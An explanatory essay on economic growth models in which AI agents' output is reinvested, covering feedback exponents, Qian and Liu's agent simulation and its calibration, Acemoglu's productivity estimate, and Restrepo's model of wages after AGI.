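# Economic growth when AI agents reinvest what they produce

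## How growth models treat reinvestment

Growth theory explains how fast an economy's output rises, and why. In recent years, economists and AI researchers have used it to study a feedback loop in which AI systems produce goods, services or research, some of the proceeds pay for more or better AI systems, and the larger stock of AI then produces more. Depending on the model's assumptions, the growth from this loop can fade out, settle at a steady rate, or keep accelerating.

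An AI agent is an AI system that does work on its own and that its operator can copy by giving it more compute. Compute is the stock of computing capacity available to run and develop AI. Surplus is the output left after replacing the inputs that production used up or wore out. Reinvestment means spending surplus on more capital, more compute or better AI instead of on consumption.

### Output, capital and saving

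A production function gives the quantity of output produced from given quantities of inputs. It is usually written Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Capital consists of lasting inputs that are themselves produced, such as machines, buildings and chips, and investment can increase it. If Y = √(KL), an economy with 100 machines and 100 workers makes 100 units of output a year. People can consume each unit or turn it into a new machine.

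If both the machines and the workers double, output doubles from 100 to 200. Economists call this constant returns to scale, and they assume it because a second factory with the same equipment and staff as the first should make as much as the first. If only the machines double, output rises to just 141. Capital by itself has diminishing returns, because each extra machine adds less than the one before when the number of workers stays the same.

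Unlike a machine or a worker, an idea such as a better recipe can serve every bakery at once. If a technology level A multiplies the square root, doubling A along with the machines and the workers raises output from 100 to 400. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, trace these increasing returns to scale to the fact that one person's use of an idea leaves it intact for everyone else.

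Now suppose people save 20% of output and turn it into machines, while 10% of the machines wear out each year (depreciation). In the first year the economy makes 100 units, builds 20 machines and loses 10, so its stock grows from 100 machines to 110. Its surplus after replacing the worn-out machines is 90 units, of which people consume 80 and reinvest 10. By the time it has 225 machines, it makes 150 units, builds 30 machines and loses 22.5, and the growth of the machine stock has dropped from 10% a year to about 3%. At 400 machines it builds 40 and loses 40, so growth stops. If people saved 30% instead, growth would still stop, but at 900 machines.

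### Why people set the pace

The ceiling exists because the workforce stayed at 100. Higher output pays for more machines but does not create more workers. Trammell and Korinek (2023) build their review of the field, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, on this asymmetry. Rich countries have kept growing anyway because technology has made each worker roughly 2% more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution.

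In *Transformative AI*, a keynote at the Bank of England, Korinek (2026) divides economic history by which inputs could be reproduced and which were scarce. Before industry, land was scarce and the population could grow to fill it. In the industrial age, capital became reproducible and labour became the bottleneck. He argues that sufficiently capable AI would make labour reproducible too.

How much a fixed workforce limits growth depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If machines become 1% cheaper relative to workers and firms respond by raising the ratio of machines to workers by 2%, the elasticity is 2. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero because people buy them in equal numbers whatever their relative price. The elasticity is low between food and other goods, and high between handmade and factory-made goods.

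The standard formula is Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), in which the elasticity equals 1/(1 − ρ). The square-root economy above is the case where the elasticity is exactly one. Keep its 100 workers, multiply the machines by a hundred, and the outcomes spread widely:

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 machines | Output with 10,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 198 |
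| 1 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 3,025 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 100 | 5,050 |

When the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers is 0.5, output can never exceed 200, however many machines the economy has, because workers are scarce. Above one, workers still add to output but are not essential, and machines alone can in principle sustain growth if they produce more than enough to replace those that wear out. The current estimates that Trammell and Korinek cite for capital and labour are at or below one. Much of the disagreement about AI and growth is over whether AI will raise this elasticity, and in which kinds of work.

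### Machines that multiply and machines that improve

AI enters these models through two channels. In self-replication, machines do the work that people used to do, including making machines. In self-improvement, machines do the research that improves them.

If machines can do everything, including building more machines, output in the example becomes Y = A × K, where A is now what one machine produces in a year. With A set to 1, a hundred machines make 100 units, from which the economy builds 20 machines while it loses 10, so it grows by 10%. With a thousand machines, it makes 1,000 units, builds 200 machines and loses 100, so it still grows by 10%. Returns do not diminish because extra machines no longer need extra workers. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) describes such "artificial labour" as a hybrid because it performs tasks as a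 worker does, but people can own it and invest in more of it, as with any machine.

The growth rate in this economy is the saved share of output times A, the productivity term, minus depreciation. A technical note by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving illustrates A with machines that each year produce one dollar of output for every two dollars they are worth, so A is 0.5. With the example's saving rate of 20% and depreciation rate of 10%, growth is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1, which is zero, because the saved output is only enough to replace the machines that wear out. Full automation removes the limit that labour placed on growth, but the growth rate still depends on how productive the machines are, how quickly they wear out and how much of their output is saved.

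Self-improvement affects growth through A. If research raises A from 1 to 1.5, growth in the example doubles from 10% to 20% a year, and if research keeps raising A, growth keeps accelerating. Research may not be able to do this, because it has diminishing returns of its own, with the easy discoveries tending to come first. For this reason, Trammell and Korinek find that automating production dramatically raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, while automating research alone may not.

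In a more modest version of the loop, AI is one of the inputs to making AI. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) compares an economy where the AI sector runs on labour with one where it can also use its own output. At any given level of AI productivity, the two economies are identical until firms making final goods have replaced all the labour that AI can replace. After that, growth stagnates in the first economy and continues in the second, where the gap between the wages of workers whom AI complements and those whom it can replace also keeps widening. In this model, a reinvestment loop therefore need not show up in growth figures immediately.

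### The feedback exponent

A single equation covers most of these cases:

dx/dt = c × x^p

The left side is the yearly increase in x, where x is whatever accumulates (machines, compute, the efficiency of AI software). c is a constant, and p is the feedback exponent, which measures how strongly a larger x speeds up the production of more x.

The exponent p differs between variants of the example economy. In each variant, machines don't wear out, people save 10% of output, and machines are counted in hundreds, so x starts at 1 and c is 0.1. With a fixed workforce, output is proportional to the square root of the number of machines, so p is 0.5. With self-replicating machines, output is proportional to their number, so p is 1. If those machines also improve as they multiply, so that quadrupling their number doubles what each one makes, p is 1.5.

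| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |

All three start out growing at 10% a year. By year 10 the rate has fallen to about 7% where p is 0.5 and risen to 20% where p is 1.5. Where p is 1 the rate stays at 10%, and economists call growth at a constant percentage rate exponential. Its year 10 figure is 2.72, rather than the 2.59 of a savings account that adds 10% once a year, because the equation adds the gains continuously. The first two columns are still close after ten years, and all three look alike for the first few.

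Under this equation, if p is above 1, x becomes infinite at time 1/[(p − 1) × c × x₀^(p−1)], where x₀ is the starting value. Here that is 1/(0.5 × 0.1), or year 20. Aghion and colleagues derive the same formula with c set to one.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express the exponent as an elasticity, the percentage by which the yearly gain rises when x rises by 1%. This is different from the elasticity of substitution. Growth fades if the exponent is below one, holds steady if it equals one, and accelerates if it is above one. They also warn that the exponent can change. If AI speeds up one part of AI development but not another, the slower part becomes the constraint and the exponent falls, so what looked like the start of runaway growth turns out to be a temporary spurt.

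If an equation gives an infinite value in year 20, something left out of it, perhaps a physical limit or a shortage, must begin to limit growth by then. The infinite value is not a forecast, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working in the field believes a real quantity will become infinite. The equation may still describe the earlier years well, and in the example those years include a 400-fold increase.

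Ord also shows how much the results depend on treating the loop as continuous. In practice, someone has to design a chip, build it and install it before it can help with the next one. If the p = 1.5 case runs in yearly steps, so that each year's gain starts contributing only in the following year, x is about 53 in year 20. It is growing very fast, and the growth rate is still rising, but x stays finite in every later year. To reach infinity by a fixed date, the time around the loop would itself have to shrink quickly towards zero. Growth is accelerating if its percentage rate keeps rising, and explosive only if the model also reaches infinity at a finite date.

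### What to ask of any model

The models are better grouped by three features than by their headline results: whether returns diminish, what supplies and finances the capital, and who buys the output.

Returns can diminish even when the workforce isn't fixed, because land and energy may run short or new ideas may become harder to find. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) treats growth as depending on whether feedback loops are stronger than drags like these. A modeller who sets p above 1 assumes from the start that they are.

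For capital to grow, somebody has to save, and the saved output has to be turned into chips, buildings and power plants. Edhan and Hellman point out that part of the money may come from wages. Workers' savings then help to pay for the machines that replace them, so automation that moves too fast can shrink its own funding. They call it "automation breakaway" when saving out of the income from machines and artificial labour covers all the investment that further automation needs. Cunningham and colleagues note that the output reinvested in their model may be a country's GDP or the revenue of a single AI firm, which sells its services, buys chips with the proceeds and then has better services to sell.

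The question of who will buy the output rarely comes up in growth models, because most assume that all goods are sold and no workers are idle. Trammell and Korinek state this assumption openly and consider it harmless for an economy like that of the United States over the past century, but less safe if wages fall a great deal. In the self-replicating economy above, people consume 80 of every 100 units. If wages have largely disappeared, people must get the income to buy those 80 units from another source, the machines' owners must consume more, or the output must go into more machines.

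In most of these models, an AI agent's owner decides whether to reinvest what it earns. Suppose an agent does a job for $100 and uses up $30 of electricity and chip life. The remaining $70 belongs to the person or firm that owns the agent, who may spend it on chips or pay it out as a dividend. The agent is capital and has no say in the decision. In a rarer kind of model, which Korinek wrote in 2018 and Trammell and Korinek summarise, robots are economic agents in their own right and absorb part of output to keep going, much as people consume. In that model, both wages and the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, can fall to zero unless maintaining the robots still requires people.

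Growth is the same whether an owner or an agent keeps and reinvests the whole $70, because both add the same number of chips. But the two cases differ in who ends up holding the wealth, whether anyone is tempted to spend it, and who is left to buy what the chips produce. "Reinvestment by AI agents" usually means reinvestment by the people or firms that own them, and writers who mean agents with earnings of their own should say so.

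## A fixed stock of resources divided between people and AI agents

The simplest economy with AI agents is one where nobody reinvests what they make. In *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, Qian and Liu (2025) simulate such an economy over 20 years with figures for China. The workforce stays at 770 million and the stock of resources stays at $99.6 trillion, which was China's capital stock in 2019. People use part of the resources and agents use the rest.

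The economy starts with 149.5 million AI agents, and 5 million more arrive each year regardless of how much it produces. The starting number is a count of people, which Qian and Liu get by multiplying China's 230 million generative AI users by 65%, the share of respondents in a business survey who used it regularly.

AI capability, s, follows an S-curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. It is 0.13 at the start, 0.5 in year 5 and almost 1 in year 20. Fully mature AI gets 20% more out of its resources than AI with no capability, so 20 years of AI progress make the agents' resources about 17% more effective.

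### Five versions of the economy

Output depends on workers and resources much as in the square-root formula, but with powers of 0.586 and 0.414 instead of one half each. The power 0.586, written α, is labour's share of China's national income. In the table, N is the number of workers, A is the number of agents, R is all resources, and R_H is the part that people use. E is the part that agents use, R_A, multiplied by (1 + 0.2s) to allow for their capability.

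| Version | What the agents do | Output |
|---|---|---|
| People only | There are none | 90 × N^0.586 × R^0.414 |
| Assistants | Make people more productive | 90 × N^0.586 × R_H^0.414 × [1 + 0.55 × (E/R_H)^0.35] |
| Connected assistants | The same, with a gain from links between agents | Assistants' output × [1 + 0.07 × (A/N)²] |
| Independent producers | Produce on their own | 90 × N^0.586 × R_H^0.414 + 481 × A^0.586 × E^0.414 |
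| Connected producers | The same, with a gain from links between agents | As above, with the agents' term × [1 + 0.07 × (A/N)²] |

People alone produce $9.03 trillion every year. With 15% of resources going to agents as assistants, output reaches $11.14 trillion by year 20, 23.4% more. Almost all of that gain is immediate. The formula gives 21.8% with the starting values, and output grows by only 1.3% in total over the next 20 years. The initial jump comes mainly from the 0.55, which Qian and Liu take from an experiment where programmers using the coding assistant Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster. They apply it to every kind of work in the country.

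They also find that the best division of resources in this version gives people 76% and agents 24%. Raising the agents' share from 15% to 24% increases the gain only slightly, from 23.4% to about 24.2%.

The network gain rests on Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value rises with the square of the number of its members. The paper's abstract describes the resulting growth as far exceeding the sum of individual contributions, but in the simulation the network gain adds only 0.15% to output in the first year and 0.40% by year 20. These figures match a coefficient of 0.04. The paper gives a coefficient of 0.07, taken from research on the networking site LinkedIn, which would produce 0.26% in the first year and about 0.7% by year 20.

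If agents that produce on their own get 15% of resources, the formula puts output 54% higher from the outset than in the version with assistants. Qian and Liu conclude that independent agents offer stronger and more lasting growth. Adding the network effect to the model with independent agents changes little. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (Qian and Liu, 2025), a follow-up comparing China with the United States, reports that the effect raises China's output by 0.10% at first and 0.33% after 20 years.

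### The best split

For independent producers, Qian and Liu set the agents' share of resources at 5%, on the grounds that AI use in China is broad but immature. They do not work out which share would maximise output, although their formula gives an answer. Write output as

Y = a × R_H^(1−α) + b × R_A^(1−α)

where a collects everything that makes people productive apart from their resources (90 × N^α), and b does the same for agents (481 × A^α × (1 + 0.2s)^(1−α)). Each group has diminishing returns, so it pays to move resources towards whichever group would gain more from the next unit. Output is highest when the next unit would add the same amount in either place:

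a × R_H^(−α) = b × R_A^(−α)

Rearranging gives

R_A / R_H = (b/a)^(1/α)

With the starting values, b/a is 2.07 and 1/α is 1.71, so agents should have 3.45 times the resources that people have. That is 78% of the total, compared with the 5% that Qian and Liu assume. By year 20, with more agents and better AI, the best share for agents is 87%. People still get some resources because the first resources that either group receives are very productive. Comparative advantage, the usual reason for dividing work between unequal producers, does not apply because both groups make the same good.

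With the same workers, agents and capital, the economy would initially produce $14.2 trillion at a 5% share and $21.7 trillion, or 52% more, at a 78% share. Taken literally, the model implies that China should hand over more than three quarters of its buildings and machines to AI agents at once. Few people would accept that conclusion, and the most likely reason the model implies it is the number 481.

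### Where the agents' efficiency comes from

Qian and Liu set people's efficiency at 90, the value that reproduces China's 2010 output from its workers and capital. For 2019, when the capital stock was two and a half times as large, they set aside a tenth of it for AI agents. People using the other nine tenths at an efficiency of 90 would have produced about $8.7 trillion, but actual GDP was $14.56 trillion. The paper attributes the remaining $5.9 trillion, about 40% of GDP, to 100 million AI agents, which would have needed an efficiency of 481 to produce it.

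The 100 million agents did not exist in 2019, before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and nothing like them was producing two fifths of China's output. The $5.9 trillion covers everything that raised measured output between 2010 and 2019 apart from extra capital, including better technology and management, better-educated workers and people leaving farms for factories. It may also include inflation, because the GDP figures appear to be in current dollars while the capital figures are at constant prices. Growth economists call this kind of remainder total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of capital and labour, and treat it as a measure of everything they have not counted separately. The follow-up paper repeats the procedure for the United States, in effect crediting agents with about 30% of American GDP in 2019.

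An efficiency of 481 means that an agent produces 5.3 times as much as a person with the same resources. If agents were as efficient as people, the best share for them would be 17%. The assumed 5% would be right if their efficiency were about 41. So the formula for the split is sound, but we can learn very little about China from the 78% or from the finding that independent agents far outproduce assistants.

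### Why growth fades

The calibration affects how much the economy produces, but whether it keeps growing depends on the assumptions that the stock of resources is fixed and that new agents arrive at a slow, steady rate.

With fixed resources, extra agents have diminishing returns, and twice as many agents produce only 1.5 times as much. Adding five million agents a year also increases their number by a smaller percentage over time, from 3.3% in the first year to 2% in year 20. If agents produce on their own with a 5% share of resources, output grows by 0.9% in the first year and by nearly 1% around year 5, when AI is improving fastest. Growth falls to 0.56% by year 20 and below 0.3% by year 100.

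Even with the network effect, the percentage growth rate of output falls towards zero. Once AI has matured, the agents' output rises at most with the 2.59th power of their number (0.59 from their work and 2 from the squared network term), and their number rises linearly. A quantity that follows the 2.59th power of time grows at a rate of 2.59 divided by the number of years elapsed, so growth in output cannot exceed 2.6% in year 100 or 0.26% in year 1,000. The curve on the chart still bends upwards, which Qian and Liu describe as accelerated growth.

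In their follow-up, Qian and Liu assume that the number of agents China adds each year rises gradually from 5 million to 6 million. They had no count of software agents, so they used installations of industrial robots as a guide. The total number of agents then grows with the square of time, which delays the slowdown but does not prevent it.

### Letting agents pay for more agents

Nothing in the model connects the output to the arrival of new agents. The calculation here, which is not Qian and Liu's, makes that connection by changing one line. In place of "5 million new agents a year", it uses

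new agents per year = c × the agents' output

so the agents' owners spend a constant fraction of what the agents make on more agents, at a constant price. The constant c is set so that 5 million arrive in the first year, as in the original. If the owners spend 1% of the agents' output, that works out at roughly $11,000 per agent. AI capability stays at its starting level and agents never wear out.

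When resources are fixed, the agents' output rises as their number raised to the power α. The feedback exponent is therefore 0.59, which is below one, so growth still slows. If the agents' resources grow in step with their number, each new agent is as well equipped as the last, so the exponent is one and growth is exponential. The table shows the number of agents as a multiple of the starting number, using the paper's value of 0.07 for the network effect.

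| Rule for new agents | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million a year (the original) | 1.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| Bought from output, fixed resources | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.2 |
| Bought from output, resources grow in step | 2.0 | 5.3 | 28 |
| Fixed resources, with network effect | 1.8 | 3.6 | 8.8 (infinite in year 193) |
| Resources grow in step, with network effect | 2.0 | 5.5 | infinite since year 89 |

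Reinvestment by itself makes little difference for the first 20 years. Over a century, it matters more whether the resources grow too. Qian and Liu assume they stay fixed, but in their own data China's capital stock rose from $39.3 trillion to $99.6 trillion in the nine years before their simulation starts. It also wouldn't cost much for resources to keep pace with the number of agents. At a 5% share, each agent works with about $33,000 of capital, so equipping 5 million new ones would take $167 billion a year, or 3% of what the agents produce.

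The infinities come from the squared network term. With fixed resources, the feedback exponent starts at about 0.59 and rises as agents multiply. It reaches 0.72 at one agent per worker and passes one only at 1.9 agents per worker, ten times the starting number. The LinkedIn estimate describes people on a website, in a network approaching 100% of its potential users, so the explosion happens outside the range that the evidence covers. When resources grow in step, any network effect of this form, however weak, pushes the exponent above one from the start, so a term that adds less than 1% to output over 20 years determines whether growth is steady or explosive.

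### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known estimate of AI's effect on productivity, which is based on individual tasks, also leaves out reinvestment. The economist Daron Acemoglu circulated it in May 2024 and later published it in a journal as *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025). The paper uses a version of Hulten's theorem, in which the gain to the whole economy equals the share of work that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on that work. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 10%, the economy produces 0.5% more from the same inputs.

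Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66% over ten years. He multiplied four numbers: the share of GDP made up of tasks exposed to AI (20%), the share of those tasks that firms would find it profitable to automate within the decade (23%), the average saving on labour costs (27%), and labour's share of the cost of the work (53.5%). He then lowered the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments had measured easy tasks, where success is simple to define, and much of the remaining work is harder for AI to learn.

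This is a one-off rise in the level of output, equal to 0.07% a year over ten years. The gains then stop unless AI takes on more tasks or does them more cheaply. Qian and Liu cite Acemoglu's figure to show how limited some economists expect the effects to be. But excluding the jump on the first day, output in their assistants' version also grows by less than 0.07% a year.

Acemoglu's forecast has barely changed since. In June 2026 he told *Fortune* that he expected TFP to rise by about 0.55%, with 5% of tasks automated and GDP up by 1% to 1.5%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also install more capital when productivity goes up. In a later essay, which Inc. Russia summarises, he explains how he reached the 5%. He estimates that AI should be able to do 20% of American work by the end of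 the 2020s, but counts only a quarter of that because electricity and computers spread slowly. He accepts that models have improved faster than he expected, but thinks the forecast is holding because few products are easy for firms to adopt. Business Today's *AI won’t take your job anytime soon* (2026) quotes him calling the figure "no more than a guesstimate".

Other economists have put different numbers into much the same formula. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an MIT Stone Center web tool updated in November 2026, compares Acemoglu's inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, also from 2024. It also includes three scenarios from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic.

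| Estimate | Work exposed | Part of it done by AI | Cost saving | Labour share | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 53.5% | 0.66% in 10 years |
| Aghion and Bunel | 60% | 50% | 40% | 57% | 6.8% in 10 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 20% | 20% | 26% | 60% | 0.7% in 6 years |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 30% | 40% | 36% | 60% | 3.1% in 6 years |
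| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 50% | 60% | 55% | 60% | 13.4% in 6 years |

(Korinek and colleagues state savings as logarithms, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80, which go into the product in that form. The table converts them to ordinary percentages.)

Aghion and Bunel's estimate is ten times Acemoglu's because they use larger values for several inputs, and the differences multiply. Three of their inputs are 3, 2.2 and 1.5 times as large as his, and their labour share is slightly higher. Acemoglu accepts that automation could bring very large gains, but told *Fortune* that they would require something close to artificial general intelligence, which he doubts is near.

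Korinek and colleagues model three scenarios, in which GDP in 2030 is 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than it would be without AI. They describe the first as only slightly above Acemoglu's estimate, and they assign no probabilities to the scenarios. Capital grows in their model because AI raises the return on it, but it follows a preset schedule. The model has no saving decisions and doesn't separate compute from other capital. Even the extreme scenario, in which GDP growth reaches 15% a year, therefore doesn't include the owners of AI choosing to reinvest its earnings.

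*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, falls between the extremes. The median forecast in every group surveyed, including academic economists and employees of AI companies, was annual GDP growth of 2.5%, compared with a typical official medium-run forecast of 2.0%. If AI explained the whole difference and that difference lasted ten years, GDP would end up about 5% higher, more than three times Acemoglu's figure.

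Productivity data cannot yet settle the question. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by US Federal Reserve staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), draws mostly on evidence up to June 2026 and finds that AI has had a small effect on aggregate productivity so far and that most firms use it lightly or not at all. These findings match Acemoglu's prediction, but they would also fit the first years of the extreme scenario, since the three scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

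## Division of labour when compute keeps growing

In Qian and Liu's economy, people and AI agents cannot specialise because they make the same good. An economy with many kinds of work allows specialisation, and some writers conclude that people will therefore keep well-paid jobs even if AI becomes better at everything. They reason that compute is scarce, so its owners will save it for the most valuable uses. Whether they are right depends on what happens to wages as compute grows.

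### The case for specialising

The argument rests on comparative advantage, the principle that each producer should do the work for which they give up the least. The blogger Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, illustrates it with a doctor's appointment. A human doctor produces $200 of value in an hour. A certain amount of compute could produce $1,000 as a doctor, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less than using it for engineering, so the compute goes to engineering and the human keeps the job, despite producing a fifth as much as the compute would. Smith thinks cheaper compute would not change this, because a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for it.

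Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a defence from 2026, adds that chips are nearing physical limits. It divides the 48-nanometre spacing of today's transistor gates by the 0.34-nanometre width of a carbon atom and concludes that density can improve only about 140-fold. But that ratio compares lengths, and shrinking transistors 140-fold in both directions would fit about 20,000 times as many on a chip. The world can also build more chips.

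When Smith republished his essay in 2026, he stressed that its argument requires a limit on AI that does not also apply to people. Compute is such a limit, but energy and land are not, because people need them too. AI's owners could outbid people for both, much as cars displaced horses from expensive city land, so he favours limits on what data centres can take. Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee good pay. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a reply to another defence of the idea, points out that people could keep an advantage in a few remaining tasks at a fraction of today's wages.

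### Restrepo's model

The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, works out what those wages would be. In his model, output comes from many kinds of work, and people or computers can do each kind. The amount done of any one kind is

X = L + Q/α

where L is the number of workers doing it, Q is the compute assigned to it, and α is the compute needed to match one worker. If computers cannot do the work at all, α is infinite. Total output has constant returns to scale.

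Restrepo assumes that α eventually becomes finite for all work, which is how he defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that total compute grows without bound. For physical work, "compute" includes the energy to run machines. He argues that enough compute could make up for the missing human touch in work such as therapy, so α would be high but finite.

He also divides work by whether growth depends on it. Bottleneck work, which in his view includes tasks such as producing energy, feeding people and advancing science, must expand or become ever more valuable for output to keep growing. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows, without its price rising indefinitely. His suggested examples are arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

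### Why output becomes a sum

Suppose all work is a bottleneck and compute has grown enough that every kind of work gets some. We can then derive output in four steps.

1. A worker doing a task frees α units of compute, so a task with L workers and Q units of compute gets as much done as one with Q + αL units and no workers.
2. Firms can move the freed compute to any other task. The economy therefore behaves as if it had a single pool of compute, made up of the real compute and the compute that workers free.
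3. Doubling the pool makes it possible to double every kind of work, which doubles output. Output is therefore a constant, A, times the pool.
4. The pool is largest when each person does whichever task within their skills has the highest α. Call the total compute that people then free H, the compute-equivalent of human skill.

The result is

Y = A × (Q + H)

Before AGI, compute and labour might multiply each other, as machines and workers do in the square-root formula, but afterwards they add. A worker's wage is then A times the compute their work frees, and it no longer rises as compute grows. The labour share, H/(Q + H), falls towards zero. If people reserve some supplementary work for themselves, that work adds a separate, bounded term to output and doesn't slow growth.

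### Bread and wine

In the slides for his paper, Restrepo considers the objection that AI should make the bread and people the wine. The following example, with numbers that are not his, shows when that division stops making sense. There are 100 workers, and output is √(bread × wine). Matching one worker takes 1 unit of compute in baking and 4 in winemaking. The last two columns show what would happen if only people were allowed to make wine.

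| Compute | Output | Wage | Labour share | Output, wine reserved for people | Wage, wine reserved for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.50 | 100% | 50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.50 | 50% | 100 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 141 | 0.71 | 50% | 141 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 200 | 1.00 | 50% | 200 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 300 | 1.00 | 33% | 283 | 1.41 |
| 1,600 | 500 | 1.00 | 20% | 400 | 2.00 |
| 3,200 | 900 | 1.00 | 11% | 566 | 2.83 |
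| 12,800 | 3,300 | 1.00 | 3% | 1,131 | 5.66 |

Between 100 and 400 units of compute, computers only bake bread and people only make wine. Wages rise because bread becomes plentiful while wine stays scarce. At 400 units, a unit of wine is worth four units of bread, as much as the compute needed to make that wine could bake. Beyond that point, it is profitable to use compute for both. People still specialise in wine, but they can no longer charge more for it than it would cost to make with compute.

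If computers made only bread, the supply of bread would keep doubling while the supply of wine stayed the same, and each doubling of compute would raise output by only 41%. Restrepo notes that in Ricardo's theory, a trading partner that is much larger than the other makes both goods and sets their relative price.

The workers would still prefer the ban. At 12,800 units, it would cut the economy's output by two thirds, but each worker would earn 5.66 instead of 1.

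Smith expected the value of compute to rise without limit, but here an extra unit adds 0.5 to output at first, then less as compute accumulates, and 0.25 from 400 units onwards. Actual prices have risen recently. The research group Epoch AI reported in May, in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% in 2026. That shows compute is scarce now, while AI still cannot do all work, but it is little guide to the distant future that Restrepo describes.

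His title refers to how little the economy would come to depend on people. If half the workers in the example stopped working, output would fall by 29% at 100 units of compute and by 1.5% at 12,800.

### Whether workers gain

Restrepo proves that total wages in the AGI economy are at least as high as in an economy with no AI. If they were lower, a representative group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as before and earn more. In the example, the wage without compute is 0.5 and the final wage is 1.

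In *Discussion*, a published response to the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object that today's economy is already partly automated, and that moving from there to full automation might make workers worse off. This can happen in Restrepo's own model. In the main columns of the table, the technology to automate winemaking exists from the start and only a shortage of compute delays its use, so wages never drop. Suppose instead that compute had reached 1,600 units before anyone discovered how to automate winemaking. On the day of the discovery, output would jump from 400 to 500 and the wage would fall from 2 to 1. Restrepo describes both kinds of transition and expects the one limited by discoveries to be more jagged and risky.

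His guarantee also requires compute and human skill to be the only scarce resources. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, an episode of their economics podcast, Benzell and Fradkin discuss what happens if other resources are scarce too. Benzell worries that AI would use up the materials people need for their work, leaving them no jobs to fall back on.

### The work that stays human

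Restrepo's reasoning puts a ceiling on the pay of Smith's doctor, who has a job that AI could do but doesn't. The doctor does a fifth of what the compute would do in an hour, and that compute is worth $2,000 elsewhere, so replacing the doctor's hour would take $400 of compute. If patients' demand pushed the value of that hour above $400, moving compute into medicine would become profitable. People can keep supplementary work only as long as it pays less than the value of the compute that would replace them.

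There may also be less supplementary work than Restrepo's examples suggest. Under the standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of 2, a 10,000-fold rise in output makes work whose quantity stays fixed 100 times as valuable. The value of such work keeps rising with output, faster or slower, at any elasticity short of perfect substitution, so all of it is a bottleneck by his definition and computers eventually do it. Customer support would count as supplementary only if people stopped wanting more of it, or if something else could replace it at a price that stayed below some limit.

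Thompson and colleagues give a formula in which output can grow forever through any single kind of work, and use it to relax the definition of AGI. They argue that compute could hardly replace athletes, because fans value human struggle, but that growth only requires AI to do enough kinds of work for output to expand without limit. Restrepo replies in slides that human performers in sport and the arts will compete with AI-made entertainment, and that even an art everyone valued infinitely would bring rising wages to only a few stars.

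### Compute and brains

To show how far the labour share could fall, Restrepo compares computers with brains. He puts the world's computing capacity at 10^21 operations a second and its long-run ceiling at 10^54. He estimates one human brain at 10^15 to 10^18, although he also gives 10^16 as the lower end. For eight billion people, that makes roughly 10^25 to 10^28, thousands to millions of times his figure for computers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, gives Restrepo's upper estimate for one brain, 10^18, as the total for all human brains, which would mean that computers overtook humanity long ago.

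Restrepo's figure for computers comes from an estimate for early 2023. By the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million of Nvidia's H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* rates an H100 at 1,979 trillion low-precision operations a second, so these chips could together perform about 4 × 10^22 operations a second. All human brains together would still have 200 to 200,000 times as much computing power.

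Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put growth in computing capacity at 2.6-fold over the year to late 2026. At that pace, computers would match all human brains between about 2031 and 2039 and reach the 10^54 ceiling around the end of the century. These dates are only a rough guide to wages, which depend on how much compute AI needs to do a person's job. Better software could make that far less than a brain uses.

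### When compute does the research

Restrepo then adds a technology level, Z, that multiplies output. Research raises it according to

growth rate of Z = Z^(−β) × research work

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 3, doubling the technology level makes the next 1% improvement take eight times as much research. Once compute can do all research and production, technology grows at g/β and output at g × (1 + 1/β), where g is the growth rate of compute. With g at 30% a year and β at 3, technology grows by 10% and output by 40%. To get the most from its compute over time, the economy would devote less than a quarter of it to research in the long run, and more at first if knowledge had fallen behind.

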